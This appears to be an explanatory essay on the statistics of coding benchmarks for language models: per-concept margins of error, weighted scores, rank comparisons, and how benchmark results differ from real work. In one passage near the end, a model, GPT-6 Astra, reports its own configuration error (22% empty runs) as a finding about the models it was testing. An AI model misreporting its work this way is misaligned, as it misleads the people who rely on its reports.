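With 40 tasks per knowledge unit (KU) and a pass rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. If the tests really used about 260 new tasks, there were only about 24 per KU, and the margin would be about 20 points. Running each task several times reduces the error from randomness in a model's answers, but not the error from which 40 tasks GPT-4o-mini happened to write. For example, a model that always passes 20 of them and always fails the other 20 will score 50% no matter how many attempts it gets.

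Large differences in score are unlikely to be due to chance. Gemma 3 leads StarCoder2 by 41 points on networking, more than four times the standard error of the difference. StarCoder2 leads by 21 points on databases, which is about the largest gap that chance could plausibly produce if the two models' results were independent. Because both models attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task would probably be more precise, but that requires results for individual tasks.

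The results also allow 231 comparisons, since seven models make 21 pairs and each pair can be compared on eleven KUs. Even if all the models were equally good at everything, about 12 of those comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level. Someone who searches the results for each model's strengths and weaknesses will therefore find some that aren't real.

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues suggest that the maintainers of a project that relies heavily on databases could choose the model with the best database score. The study's figures could help them rule out Granite 3, at 0.20, but not choose between StarCoder2, at 0.55, and Llama 3, at 0.54. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 385 database tasks, or more than 4,200 tasks to do the same for all eleven KUs. The suggestion that maintainers generate tasks from their own code is more promising, because they can devote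 all the tasks to the few concepts they care about.

### Alternatives to a single total

The simplest improvement is to report scores on the old and new tasks separately. GPT-4o-mini would then score 0.89 on HumanEval and 0.46 on the new tasks. Readers could compare the HumanEval score with earlier results, and neither score would depend on how many tasks the designer wrote.

Xia and colleagues reported a score and a rank for each set of transformed tasks in EvoEval. Separate scores can help explain a drop. When a model does worse on tasks that were only reworded, missing concepts can't be the cause. Xia and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were especially sensitive to such rewording, which a single average over all seven sets would hide.

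Designers who still want one number can weight the concept scores to match a stated target, as described earlier for shares in real code. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* defines a target score this way for levels of difficulty, and the same calculation works for concepts. The results below apply three targets to the KU study's concept scores: equal weights, the eleven KUs' shares in real code, and a project that needs only databases and serialization, in equal parts.

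| Model | Equal weights (%) | Real-code shares (%) | Databases and serialization (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 58 | 51 | 61 |
| Llama 3 | 53 | 46 | 67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 34 | 53 |
| Granite 3 | 45 | 28 | 50 |
| StarCoder2 | 44 | 27 | 68 |

StarCoder2 ranks last of the five models on the first two targets and first on the third, though its lead over Llama 3 there is too small to be meaningful. All five models score lower when concepts are weighted by their share of real code than when they are weighted equally, because object-oriented programming and exception handling then make up 73% of the score.

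Concentrating the weight on two concepts also makes the score less precise. Gemma 3's 58% has a margin of error of about 4 points, while its 51% under the concentrated weights has a margin of about 8, which is what roughly a quarter as many tasks would give. A designer who plans to report a weighted score should write more tasks for the concepts with the most weight.

A mathematical argument supports equal weights when nobody knows which concepts will matter. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* proves a version of it for difficulty. Suppose model A leads model B by an average of 10 points across four concepts, but nobody knows how that lead is spread. With equal weights, A's lead is 10 points however it is spread. With weights of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, A could be 20 points behind on the heavily weighted concept and 20 points ahead on each of the others. Its average lead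 would still be 10 points, but its weighted score would be 8 points lower than B's. Any unequal weighting carries some risk of this kind. The argument doesn't apply to someone who knows which concepts their project needs.

Another option is to compare the models' ranks instead of their scores. If the new tasks were harder by the same amount for every model, their order should stay roughly the same, so a change of order seems like better evidence of uneven skills than a general drop in scores. The rank correlation between the seven models' scores on HumanEval and MBPP is about 0.88, compared with about 0.70 between HumanEval and the new tasks. That difference comes mostly from the two OpenAI models, and with only seven models it could easily be chance.

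If models rank differently on an augmented benchmark than on the original, the two sets of tasks measure different things, but missing concepts are only one possible reason. EvoEval changed the order of the models considerably while mostly keeping HumanEval's concepts. Xia and colleagues thought that some models had been overfitted to HumanEval, and different levels of difficulty can also change the order.

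A current model can also lead another overall but trail it in one field. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an overall capabilities index and also calculates versions for particular fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A programmer who chose by the overall index alone would pick the model that scores lower on software engineering.

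### From functions to a programmer's work

Even precise scores for every KU would leave out much of programming, because each task requires one self-contained piece of code. The scores don't measure whether a model can find the right file in a large project, change one module without breaking another, or keep to the design of existing classes. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues suggest that future work could treat knowledge of how to organise modules and resolve dependencies as additional KUs.

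Concept scores also don't show how well a model will do on a task that needs several concepts together. Gemma 3 scored 0.59 on classes, 0.32 on files and 0.33 on exceptions. The average is 0.41, but if a feature needed one piece of code of each kind, and success on each were independent, the model would get all three right only 6% of the time. The real rate is probably higher, since a model that handles one piece well may be more likely to handle the others, but it can't be worked out from the average.

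Tests on real jobs show more clearly how far benchmark scores can be from usable work. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt per task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

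In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work from an employee, even though 65% would be a respectable benchmark score. In one experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The code ran, so a test that checked only for that would have missed the mistake.

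A newer round had a similar result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met Epoch's standard for employees.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons for such gaps. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to mark and that separate new models from older ones, without comparing the models with human work. Developers also sometimes train models for particular benchmarks. Adding tasks on threads and files to HumanEval would not fix any of these problems. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, which short tasks with automatic tests resemble most, and worse on work that required judgement.

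Epoch's 11 tasks come from one research organisation and are too few for precise comparisons. Their average also depends on which tasks are included. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Keeping the task would probably have raised Fable's average without any change in the model. The reason for removing it was more useful than either average, because it identified a job that a model could do well enough for people to rely on it.
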